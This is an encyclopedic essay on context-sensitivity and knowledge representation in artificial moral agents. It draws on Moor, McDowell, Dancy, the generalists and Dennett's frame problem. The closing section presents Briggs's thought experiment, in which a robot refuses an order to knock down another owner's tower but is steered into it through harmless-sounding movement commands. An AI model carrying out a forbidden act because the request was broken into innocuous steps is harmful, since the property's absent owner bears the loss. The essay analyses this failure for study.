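# Context-sensitivity and knowledge representation in artificial moral agents

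## What it means for a moral machine to know its context

An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Philosophers and engineers study such machines under several names, including machine ethics, machine morality and robot ethics. Much of their disagreement is about what the machine has to know about its situation and in what form it should keep that knowledge. The issue arises because the same act can be required in one setting and forbidden in another.

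In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) describe a person whose phone rings in a library. The person whispers "hold on", leaves the building and takes the call outside in a normal voice. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that the ringing brings to mind at least three norms: that one should answer a call, that one should not talk on the phone in a library, and that one may whisper there briefly. The first two conflict for as long as the person is inside. The permission to whisper eases the conflict for a few seconds, and leaving the building ends it.

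A robot assistant that was to do the same would have to know roughly this:

- It is in a library, and in a part of it where people read. The checkout desk may have looser customs.
- Ringing and talking disturb readers, and whispering disturbs them much less.
- A caller who hears nothing will think the line is dead or take offence, whereas "hold on" buys a minute.
- "Briefly" means a few words. Ten minutes of whispering would break the norm that two whispered words respect.
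- The library's norms stop somewhere, perhaps at the street door, perhaps already in the lobby.
- The colour of the phone makes no difference to any of this.

Most of the list is ordinary knowledge about buildings, telephones and people, and hardly any of it is moral belief. DARPA, the US military research agency that funded the work, retold the story in its announcement *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) and added that an automatic phone-answering system of the time would not have shown this kind of tact. Its programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, attributed the difficulty to the number of norms as well as their subtlety. He said that people seem to hold an enormous number of norms, that any one situation activates only a few of them, and that they can conflict and keep changing.

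### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Calling a machine an "artificial moral agent" here does not imply that it is conscious, or that anyone could hold it responsible. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, describe the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents, and put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical or free. They disagree among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but think the work can go ahead regardless. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 such machines, prefer the term "ethical machine" because philosophers dispute what an agent is and some hold that moral agency requires consciousness.

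Most writers on the subject start from the philosopher James Moor's distinction between four kinds of ethical agent. In Moor (2007), *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, a machine whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. For example, a cash machine checks the account and pays out the right sum, and an aircraft sounds an alarm when it flies too near the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do in them, and resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality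 (mental states that are about something) and free will. Moor recommends the explicit agent as the target for research because implicit agents are too modest an aim and full ones may never exist.

Two imaginary phones illustrate the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents. The first mutes itself whenever its location sensor places it inside a library. It is an implicit ethical agent because it only carries out a decision its designer made about libraries. The second uses information about the place, the caller and the people nearby to choose whether to ring, vibrate or answer with a whispered message, so it is at least on the way to being an explicit ethical agent. The first phone will do well in every situation its designer foresaw but may do badly in others, such as when the library has closed for the night and the caretaker's family is trying to reach her.

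Moor describes a machine that turns from good to bad without any change in itself. The "Goodman agent", named after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is a program that compares dates and stores each year as two digits. It does its job until the end of 1999. From 2000 on, it treats new dates as earlier than old ones and does harm, because its code relies on an assumption that is no longer true.

The line between implicit and explicit is not sharp, and Moor allows that it may sometimes be a matter of degree. Definitions of "explicit" also differ. Moor requires only that the machine has general principles or acts as if it had them, while Tolmeijer and colleagues require that the normative premises can be found directly in its programming or reasoning. A neural network that gave sensible moral answers with no principle written inside it could therefore meet Moor's definition but not theirs.

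### Norms, contexts and stored knowledge

A norm here is an instruction to do, or not to do, an action in a context, which members of a community mostly follow and expect each other to follow. This definition, from Malle, Bello and Scheutz's *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), includes context, so an instruction without one would be incomplete as a norm, or at best a norm for every context.

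Context means the features of a situation that determine which norms apply and how much weight each one carries. Malle and colleagues list the place, the time, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. Roles are easy to overlook, but a machine that learned classroom norms by observation without distinguishing the teacher from the students would classify the teacher as repeatedly violating those norms.

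Context-sensitivity is the ability to change a moral judgment when a morally relevant feature of the situation changes, and to keep it when only irrelevant features change. A machine that changed its judgment whenever anything changed would do only the first of these.

A knowledge representation is the form in which a system stores what it knows so that it can use it. Examples include rules, weighted graphs (networks of items whose links carry numbers) and the connection strengths of a neural network. *What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) gives the classic account, in which a representation has five roles. It is a surrogate for the real thing, a commitment about what there is in the world to think about, a theory of how to reason, a medium for efficient computation, and a language in which people can express themselves. These roles can conflict. A record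 of every detail of a library would be a better surrogate, but a machine might take too long to compute an answer from it. Any usable representation leaves things out, and a machine cannot respond to a feature that the form its designer chose cannot record.

### Three demands under one word

Writers who say that a moral machine must be "sensitive to context" may be making any of three demands. Each has its own letter because a machine can meet one and fail another.

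**(a) A norm applies only in some contexts.** Talking is wrong in a place of worship and close to obligatory at a bar, as Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle observe in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*. The 2017 experiment that supplied the library phone example gives evidence of how common this is. In it, 100 people looked at photographs of everyday scenes, such as a library, a cave or a restaurant, and had a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. For each of eight scenes, the researchers took the seven permitted actions that people mentioned most. Only 5 of these 56 actions appeared in more than one scene.

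That number reflects which actions come to mind, though, and it exaggerates how much permissions differ between scenes. In a second experiment, other participants judged ready-made lists of actions. They accepted 97% of the actions from a scene's own list, but also 66% of those taken from other scenes. So roughly a third of permissions did not carry over when the scene changed. In the library, which is stricter than most places, more than half did not carry over.

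**(b) The weight of one feature depends on the others present.** In a reading room, the loudness of a voice counts against speaking. If smoke is coming out of the shelves, the same loudness in the same room seems to count in favor of speaking, because a warning needs to be loud.

Demand (b) is harder to meet than demand (a). A table with a row for each kind of place could satisfy (a), but to satisfy (b) the table would need a row for every combination of features, and twenty features that are each present or absent give 2^20 combinations, a little over a million. Demand (b) may not be real, however, since one can answer that loudness still counts against the shout and the danger merely outweighs it. If that is right, a designer needs only twenty fixed weights and some addition. The rival view, which philosophers call holism of reasons, is that a feature that counts for an act in one case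 may count for nothing, or against it, in another.

**(c) A machine needs non-moral knowledge to recognize that a norm applies.** Suppose a kitchen robot has the norm "do not serve nuts to someone with a nut allergy", but serves marzipan to a guest with this allergy. The robot has the right norm but lacks the knowledge that marzipan contains almonds.

Allen and colleagues report a real failure of the same sort. Colin Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he tried to buy petrol near the Pacific coast. Because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from home and there were no others along the way, the card company's computer flagged the account as suspicious and refused the purchase. Blocking thieves is a good rule, but the program could not tell a thief from a man who had paid for the journey by other means. A human agent corrected the mistake after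 hearing his explanation by phone. The refused petrol mattered little, but Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system turned down a life-saving operation.

Moor thought computers' lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to building moral machines, and he repeated the point in the later *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. He was judging the computers of the 2000s, which worked best in narrow, well-defined domains. Systems that have since learned from vast amounts of text hold far more of this knowledge, so the objection now has to be about whether they apply the right parts of it.

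Recognising the context is part of demand (c). Malle and colleagues describe two ways a machine might do it. It could gather features until one context becomes likely (shelves, desks and silence suggest a library) and then activate all the norms for that context. Or it could let each feature activate its own norms without identifying the context, so that a person giving a speech activates "do not interrupt" wherever the speech takes place. The second method depends on the right features occurring together in the world. With either method, the machine must still choose which features to examine, since it cannot examine them all.

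### Symbolic, connectionist and hybrid systems

A symbolic system reasons with explicit statements and rules that a person can read. In the notation of Sarathy and colleagues, a norm such as "if X is in the library, then yelling is forbidden to X" has its context conditions on the left of an arrow and its instruction on the right. Moor describes the approach as a large script that selects the information relevant to an ethical decision and then processes it into a judgment. A person can see which line produced a decision and can correct the system by editing a line. But the script has to contain every relevant condition, including whether there is smoke in the library.

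A connectionist system is a neural network, and its knowledge lies in the learned strengths of the connections between many simple units. Training adjusts these strengths over many cases until the outputs come close to the desired ones. After enough library scenes, a network might rate a shout as wrong and a whisper as acceptable, without any one connection standing for "do not shout in a library". The context is part of the input, so features can combine in ways that nobody specified. For the same reason, nobody can simply read off what the network has learned. Malle and colleagues also worry that a machine that learns only to behave like the people around it cannot distinguish norms from habits or conveniences.

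A hybrid system combines explicit norms or principles with a learning component. In the version Malle and colleagues favour, a robot starts with a set of legal, moral and social norms suited to its role and community. It then revises them based on people's instructions, their approval or disapproval, and its observations of what they do and what happens as a result, and it asks when in doubt. In 2019, Malle and colleagues considered this the safest and most effective design for the foreseeable future.

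*Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) classifies approaches by where the moral content comes from. Top-down approaches start from principles, bottom-up approaches learn from cases, and hybrids combine the two. A top-down designer might encode an ethical theory in software and use it to rank the available actions. Allen and colleagues warn that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or none. A bottom-up designer relies on learning algorithms, or on something like a child's moral upbringing, which Allen and colleagues note is unreliable in children.

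Top-down and bottom-up describe where a machine's moral content comes from, while symbolic and connectionist describe the form in which the machine stores it. Top-down systems are often symbolic and bottom-up systems are often connectionist, but other combinations are possible. An engineer could train a neural network to comply with a written principle, which would be top-down and connectionist. The learning program of Sarathy and colleagues is bottom-up and symbolic. It starts from the answers of their experimental participants and produces a list of norms that anyone can read.

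## Why a list of fixed rules may not be enough

An engineer can correct a readable list of norms line by line, but moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a list could be complete. Generalists hold that moral judgment depends on general principles, while particularists deny this. Many particularists draw on Aristotle, who thought that generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part.

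Generalists and particularists both accept that new facts can overturn a moral verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who judges an act wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again on learning that it cost many more lives. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are generalists, so particularism has to claim more than that verdicts depend on circumstances. Chappell (2005), reviewing *Ethics without Principles* by the particularist Jonathan Dancy, complains that a surprising number of writers miss this.

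Two stronger claims bear on what a machine could store. John McDowell claims that nobody could write out a good person's moral outlook as a code. Jonathan Dancy defends the holism of reasons, the view that a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another.

### McDowell on uncodifiability

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, begins with a kind person, someone who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. McDowell counts this reliable sensitivity as knowledge and asks what form the knowledge takes. A natural answer is that the person knows a universal principle, observes a fact about the situation and deduces what to do. A symbolic system whose norms read "if these conditions hold, do this" works in just that way. McDowell rejects the answer for people, in three steps:

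1. The deductive picture is correct only if someone could write out the virtuous person's outlook as a set of universal principles.
2. However subtle the person who draws up the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes that same person as wrong. This need not be a change of mind, because the code may never have captured the outlook in the first place.
3. So the virtuous person's knowledge is not knowledge of a code.

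McDowell gives the second step little direct support beyond Aristotle's authority and the remark that codification should look implausible to anyone unprejudiced. He spends most of his effort addressing the prejudice. He thinks people assume that judging consistently means following a principle that could be stated, and that a judge without such a principle must therefore be making things up from case to case.

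McDowell's reply borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to start at 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that this is going on in the same way. Everything up to 1000 fits both the rule the teacher meant and the strange one. McDowell thinks teachers are right to be confident that pupils will write 1002. But he thinks this confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that imagining a formula at work in the pupil's mind adds nothing to it. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, moral judgment is no worse off for depending on it openly.

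Adults teach children morality by showing them what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and the children go on to handle new ones. McDowell admits that this is remarkable, but argues that it would be no less remarkable if a child had extracted a universal formula from so little teaching, since the child would then have guessed something that no adult can put into words. He prefers to say that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, such teaching makes a person more sensitive to similarities between situations.

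The last part of the argument is about conflicts between concerns. Someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble acts on one concern when they could have acted on another. McDowell says that uncodifiability rules out explaining this choice by an order of importance fixed in advance, even if each type of situation has its own order. Instead, the good person sees the friend's trouble as the salient fact, and concern for friends then leads them to act on it.

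McDowell's argument also rules out a separate table of priorities for each context, which is what many engineers would build. If he is right, a phone with library norms and exceptions for smoke and the caretaker's family will still meet a case that its designer would want it to treat differently, and adding an exception for that case will not prevent further ones. His argument therefore supports a strong form of demand (a), on which a norm applies only in some contexts and nobody can list them all.

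It is less clear whether uncodifiability also supports demand (b), that the weight of one feature depends on the others present. McDowell does think that a courageous person facing danger for good reason does not weigh the danger and find it lighter. The danger is "silenced", so that in this situation it is no reason to run. But he needs this idea to explain the difference between virtue and mere self-control, and uncodifiability does not entail it. A code could be endless just because endlessly many kinds of consideration matter, even if each kind always counted in the same direction. Cullity draws this distinction in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), holding that the claim that no finite set of exceptionless principles covers morality is logically independent of the claim that reasons change direction.

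### Dancy and the holism of reasons

Dancy argues that a fact that counts in favor of an action in one case can count against it in another. Levine recounts a standard example in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*. Having borrowed a book from a man is normally a reason to return it to him, but if it turns out that he stole it, returning it to him is wrong.

Dancy's own summary of the argument, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, runs roughly as follows:

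1. Reasons for belief vary with context. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.
2. Ordinary reasons for action vary too. That an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but for a protester it can be a reason in favour.
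3. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral and which are not, so it would be strange if moral reasons followed a logic of their own.
4. Moral reasons therefore vary as well. This is the holism of reasons.
5. A moral principle has to pick out a feature that makes the same difference wherever it occurs.
6. So moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles.

In the fifth step, Dancy means two kinds of principle. An absolute principle declares every act of a certain type wrong (or right) overall. Absolute principles cannot conflict, because if two of them gave opposite verdicts on the same act, at least one would be false. For example, a phone in a library could not hold both "always answer a call" and "never talk in a library" as true absolute principles. A contributory principle makes a weaker claim, for instance that breaking a promise always counts against an act,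 even when other considerations favor it. The classic theory of this kind, W. D. Ross's from 1930, lists "prima facie duties" such as keeping promises and not causing harm. Several contributory principles can apply at once and favor different verdicts, so they are a much better model than absolute principles for a machine that adds up fixed weights.

Dancy accepts that many features matter at once but denies that each always matters in the same way. He asks what follows if someone promises not to keep their next three promises. He points out that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate but no better for it.

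A defender of fixed weights can answer, as with the shout in the library, that the theft outweighs the borrowing. This view is easy to confuse with holism because the two give the same verdict in most cases. Suppose we assign made-up weights to the reasons for and against handing the book to the man who is asking for it: having borrowed it from him counts +1, and his having stolen it counts −3. A holist can accept those numbers for each fact taken alone, but says that the borrowing counts for nothing once there is a theft.

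| Situation | Fixed weights | Holist weights |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from him, and it is his | +1 | +1 |
| Borrowed from him, and he stole it | −2 | −3 |
| Found in the street, and he stole it | −3 | −3 |

In both columns, the book should be handed over in the first case but not in the others. The verdicts differ only when another consideration brings the total close to zero. Suppose the thief's bedridden mother is halfway through the book, and her pleasure in finishing it counts +2.5. With fixed weights, a person who borrowed the book should now hand it to the thief (+0.5), but a person who found it should not (−0.5). For the holist, neither should, and it is hard to see why having borrowed the book from a thief should make the difference. The example favours Dancy only to the extent that one shares that reaction.

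For a machine, holism is demand (b) stated as a theory. In the example, a designer can meet this demand by adding a correction of −1 whenever "borrowed" and "stolen" occur together. But twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and some corrections may be needed only when four or more features occur together. The number of corrections a designer must write down depends on how regular the interactions are, which holism alone does not determine. Holism also claims only that a reason can count differently in different cases. Dancy allows that some reasons may in fact count the same way in every case, and denies only that morality needs them to.

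### Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on autonomous weapons

Neither McDowell nor Dancy was writing about machines. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turn their claims against weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. They wanted an objection that better sensors and software could never remove. John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on his blog, reduces their first objection to two premises and a conclusion:

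1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

The conclusion counts against the weapons because, in just war theory, those who fight should be able to respond to moral reasons. For the second premise, Purves and colleagues cite McDowell and Dancy, along with philosophers who hold the milder view that applying moral principles already takes a faculty of judgment. If these philosophers are right, nobody could build the faculty out of the principles. Purves and colleagues take no position on whether the faculty requires consciousness, practical wisdom or something else, but they think a programmed machine could not have it. They draw on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that a list of discrete instructions could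 never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

Danaher finds the first premise inadequately defended. Every program consists of step-by-step instructions, but these need not state moral principles. They can be instructions for generalising from a large set of sample cases. That reply was speculative in 2015. Learning from examples has since become the normal way to build the most capable AI systems, so defenders of the premise now need to argue that what such systems learn cannot amount to moral judgment.

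Even if the objection is correct, it leaves open whether a machine without moral judgment could be preferable to a person because it makes fewer mistakes. Purves and colleagues distinguish mistakes of fact, moral judgment and execution, and grant that a machine might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks a wrong target 20% of the time and a machine without moral judgment that does so 5% of the time, and asks whether anyone should prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues answer with a separate objection, that a combatant must do the right thing for the right reasons. They consider their case a serious reason against autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough gain in moral performance could outweigh.

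### The pattern argument

Danaher's reply leaves the second premise standing. Jackson, Pettit and Smith attack it, and their argument starts where McDowell's remarks on teaching do, with the fact that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples:

1. Nobody learns the word "right" from a complete list of right acts. People meet finitely many cases and then apply the word to new ones, with a good deal of agreement.
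2. If right acts had nothing in common that one could describe in non-moral terms, the old cases would give no clue to the new ones.
3. So there is a pattern among them, and anyone who has learned the word has picked it up.
4. One can state a pattern, and a statement of this one would be a moral principle.

A comparison with numbers illustrates the second step. After seeing fifty even numbers, a child can tell whether 212 belongs with them. After seeing fifty numbers drawn from a hat, the child can only guess. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think particularists are committed to the view that right acts, like the numbers from the hat, share no pattern. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, calls this commitment "shapelessness" and offers a limited defence of it.

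A second form of the argument appeals to the platitude that if a word applies to one thing and not to another, the two must differ in some other way. So two acts cannot be alike in every non-moral respect if one is right and the other wrong. Particularists can accept this, and it guarantees that some universal generalisations about right and wrong are true. But each generalisation would be an enormous list of whole situations, including details as small as the colour of the phone. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, both generalists, report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) that the two sides generally agree not to count such lists as principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

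The first form is the more serious threat, and it threatens McDowell more than Dancy. Cullity says that Jackson, Pettit and Smith are willing to accept that reasons change direction from case to case, because a pattern may contain interactions like those in the table above. They insist only that there is a pattern.

McDowell's remark about guessing a formula, written two decades earlier, is in effect a reply. If nobody can state the formula, saying that a child has grasped it does not help explain the child's success. Dancy answers that a person can master a pattern without there being a statement of it to master. He compares moral concepts with the word "and". English speakers understand "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", and they also understand the "And" in "And what do you think you are doing?" when a parent finds a child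 downstairs at midnight. Dancy denies that these uses share a core meaning. In his view, speakers have learned a range of contributions the word can make, which prepares them for new ones. In the same way, a person who understands cruelty knows the sorts of difference that an act's being cruel can make. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he therefore rejects the inference that, because people learn from instances, those instances must share a kind of similarity that only a generalist can recognise.

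Generalists have a good reply to the comparison with language. McKeever and Ridge observe that a speaker may simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern its grammar, so a skill that people exercise without stating a rule may still depend on one. Brad Hooker goes further and doubts whether particularists can explain moral education at all. Nate Jackson (2016) tries to answer this worry using John Dewey's philosophy of education.

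Whether the moral pattern can be stated depends on what counts as a statement. A trained neural network has a finite number of connection strengths, and a complete list of them specifies exactly how it will classify any case. If such a list counts as a statement, Jackson, Pettit and Smith are almost certainly right, unless human brains do something that no finite description could capture. But nobody would call a billion numbers a moral principle, and an engineer could not check them line by line. Marcello Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, which also uses neural networks to question Dancy's view, offers the more useful notion of a "surveyable" standard, meaning one of limited length and complexity. The pattern argument does not show that a surveyable standard could capture the moral pattern, because learners who start out with the right inclinations can pick up a very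 complicated pattern from few examples, and on McDowell's account human learners start out with such inclinations.

### Principles that list their own exceptions

McKeever and Ridge, in work that includes their 2006 book *Principled Ethics*, accept for the sake of argument that reasons are holistic but deny that particularism follows. Consider the principle "having borrowed a thing from someone is a reason to return it to that person, unless that person stole it". This is a principle, yet under it the borrowing is a reason in one case and no reason in another, as Dancy says. They find the same structure in Kant, whose ethics is based on principles. On their reading, Kant holds that promoting someone's happiness counts in an act's favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. If they are right, the fifth step of Dancy's argument is false, because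 a principle can specify how a feature's contribution varies.

Dancy has three answers. The first is that the exceptions have no obvious end. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, or someone forced the promise, and so on.

Dancy's second answer is that the completed formula would not be a reason. The absence of force is an enabling condition, without which the promise would not be a reason to act, but it does not itself count in favour of keeping the promise. So the long formula "I promised, it was not immoral, nobody forced me" only guarantees that it contains a reason, and Dancy asks why a reason should need a guarantee. This distinction makes little difference to what a machine does, since the same acts follow whether its designer stores "not stolen" as part of the reason or as a condition on it, but it does affect how the machine should explain its acts. A robot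 that returns a book should be able to tell the book's owner that it had borrowed it. The owner would rightly be puzzled to hear instead that there had been no theft, no threat and no fire.

The third answer is that if reasons are holistic, any exceptionless principle would be true only by a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on why the principle is true. If being good were the same property as being pleasure without malice, then pleasure would count in some cases and not in others, but the principle for when it counts would not be true by accident.

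The reply deals with the third answer but not the first, which is the one that matters for a machine because it concerns whether the list of exceptions ends. McKeever and Ridge argue that the list must end if full practical wisdom exists. On their view, a person who could judge reliably in any new situation would have to be responding to a finite number of considerations, each with a finite number of conditions that enable or defeat it. They hold that everyday moral knowledge requires only default principles, on which a feature is a reason, other things being equal. Some critics, including Mark Schroeder, respond that nobody has full practical wisdom. If moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in utterly new circumstances, it is no evidence that a complete code exists. Machines would then also have a lower standard to meet, since the skill they need to match sometimes fails.

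Richard Holton takes a middle position, on which every moral truth follows from some principle but no finite set of principles yields them all. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that, given the facts at hand, no other principle supersedes this one. Engineers use a similar formal device, the default rule, which holds unless a higher-priority rule defeats it. A machine built on Holton's view could always follow rules, but it would keep needing new ones.

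### What would still be possible if the arguments succeeded

If McDowell and Dancy are both right, an engineer must give up on a complete list of rules but can still use rules. McDowell accepts generalisations that hold for the most part, and Dancy grants that there may be some true principles. Cullity discusses a weak particularism on which some considerations can switch between counting for and against an action, while others never do. This would allow a designer to fix some weights permanently and let others depend on context. *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, which takes up a challenge from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, concedes that following rules is not enough to describe how a fully virtuous person decides, but argues that virtue still requires following rules, including absolute prohibitions. A machine could have a short list of things never to do and still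 need something other than a list for its other decisions.

Rules also remain adequate where the situations are few. A phone that can detect only whether the library is open, whether it is in a reading area and whether there is an alarm can distinguish eight situations, and its designers can discuss all eight. McDowell's troublesome cases arise because life is open-ended. But the eight situations are exhaustive only in terms of what the phone detects, and the caretaker's family can still ring at midnight with an emergency that none of the eight covers. So the machine must have few inputs, and someone must also control what can happen around it, as a bank largely does at a cash machine.

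Learned competence survives as well, which leaves the objection of Purves and colleagues open to challenge whether the generalists or Dancy is right. If people learn a pattern that could be stated, as the generalists hold, moral judgment may be codifiable after all. If they master the pattern from cases without any such statement, as Dancy holds, the lack of a code is not in itself an obstacle, and a machine might learn the same way. Defenders of the objection would have to claim that human learners have something machines lack that makes this mastery possible.

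McDowell suggests that people find the same things similar because they share a nature and a way of life. His argument does not show whether a machine that learns from human examples comes to share that sense of similarity, which depends on the particular machine. If it does not, it could agree with its teachers on every case they had tried and then, without warning, depart from them on a new one, like the pupil who is taught to add 2 and writes 1004 after 1000. McDowell thinks a shared form of life justifies confidence that this will not happen between people, but someone would have to give other grounds for the same confidence in a machine.

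Even if the generalists are right, engineers would not have a usable list of rules. Philosophers distinguish principles that explain why acts are right, which Ridge and McKeever call standards, from guides that help someone decide. Ridge and McKeever compare standards to the stock market maxim "buy low and sell high", which defines success but is useless as advice. The utilitarian principle that one should do whatever produces the most happiness is a very short code, but most of its defenders do not recommend it for everyday decisions, because the consequences of an act are too many and too far-reaching to trace in time. If the utilitarians are right, a machine that stored this principle would have a complete moral code, but it would still have to work out which consequences of an act, such as answering the phone, were worth examining.

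## How a machine finds the facts that matter

A machine whose rules are narrower than the utilitarian principle must also work out which consequences of its acts are worth examining. "Do not disturb readers" is a short rule, but a phone can apply it only if its program works out which of its possible actions would disturb them. Ringing would disturb them, and vibrating might if the phone is on a wooden table.

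The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which facts and consequences matter without examining all of them. The early AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a narrower puzzle about how to represent change. Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, used it for the wider difficulty, which is the one that bears on moral machines.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett, a philosopher of mind, tells a story about a robot called R1. Its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored this fact, but it never inferred that pulling the wagon out would also bring out the bomb.

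The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. In the same room, it proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

The designers' last model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and has to put each one on a list, and the bomb goes off again.

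R2D1 fails because sorting implications takes at least as long as deriving them. To act in time, a robot must skip most implications without deriving them, and it must skip the right ones. If R1's owner had been asleep in the corridor, R1 would have broken any norm against endangering people, however carefully its designers had installed that norm.

More knowledge would not have saved R1D1. Dennett supposes that it knew the probability of every effect it could detect: 0.5 that the door opens inwards, 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves. Only the last number matters here, but nothing about the number itself shows that. A machine could have all the right expectations and still be unable to find the one it needs, so Dennett concludes that the frame problem is different from the old philosophical problem of how to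 form correct expectations from experience.

### Why a rule about relevance does not help

Early planning programs described a situation in logical axioms and deduced what an action would do to it. They also needed axioms for what each action leaves unchanged. For example, a program needs an axiom that a blue block stays blue when the robot moves it, another for when the robot picks it up, and another for when the robot hands it over. A single axiom that blue things stay blue would be false, since the robot may also be able to paint them. With 50 kinds of action and 200 features, a designer would need about 10,000 of these "frame axioms". SHAKEY, an early robot at the research institute SRI, could use this method because its surroundings were so bare that it could go through all the axioms.

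An obvious way to reduce the computation is to assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. In Dennett's midnight-snack example, he carries a plate of turkey from the kitchen to the table. If the definition of carrying includes only the plate's movement, the program concludes that the turkey is still in the kitchen, which is the same mistake R1 made. A designer can repair the definition, but Dennett expects each repair to create new problems elsewhere.

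Adding axioms about relevance does no better, for a reason Dennett takes from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In classical logic, a new axiom can add conclusions but never remove any. So a program given axioms about relevance still derives all the useless conclusions, and also derives that they are useless.

People reason differently, as McCarthy's version of an old puzzle shows. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge, yet most people assume that there is none, that the boat has oars and that it does not leak, and they would give up any of these assumptions if told otherwise. Logics with default rules, such as those that resemble Holton's "that's it" clause, also allow conclusions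 to be withdrawn. Dennett thinks they may be part of a solution. A default gives a machine an assumption to work with in the meantime, but the machine still has to detect exceptions. A phone that stays silent in the library by default needs some way to recognize that smoke is relevant to whether it should ring.

Minsky and Roger Schank proposed storing stereotypes of familiar situations, which direct a program's attention to certain features and fill in the rest. People seem to handle a library in a similar way. Dennett grants that such programs did well when the world fitted their stereotypes, but says that when it did not, they behaved like insects misled by their own instincts, and a designer had to step in. His criticism was of stereotypes that programmers wrote by hand, so it does not apply in that form to systems that acquire their own from large amounts of text. Experiments are needed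 to show how well these systems pick out morally relevant facts.

Dennett does not hold machines to a superhuman standard. People overlook large and obvious flaws in their own plans, for example when they try to get a piano upstairs. He suspects that people stay out of trouble more by remembering stories about others' blunders and checking their progress as they go than by planning well.

### A perfect rule with the wrong input

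In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, the roboticist Gordon Briggs applies the frame problem to moral machines. He complains that designers of such machines, whether they use logic or neural networks, assume that the important facts are already available, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. He therefore imagines a deliberately trivial case, in which a robot's ethics are so simple that they cannot be at fault.

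The robot, M1, stands in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours, and it has information about who owns each one. Its only moral rule is that knocking down a tower that does not belong to its operator is unethical. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, and all the others belong to the operator.

When the operator orders M1 to knock down the red tower of cans, it refuses, as it should. But M1 also accepts simple movement commands, such as "turn left" and "go straight". The operator steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 crashes into the tower.

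The rule worked correctly both times. In the first case, the order described the forbidden act, so the rule applied. In the second, the order described only a movement, going straight, and nothing in M1's store connected that movement with a falling tower, so the rule did not apply. This is a very clear example of demand (c), the need for non-moral knowledge. Briggs makes the general point that even a flawless ethical reasoner depends on whatever translates camera images and commands into morally relevant facts, and will behave wrongly if the translation is wrong.

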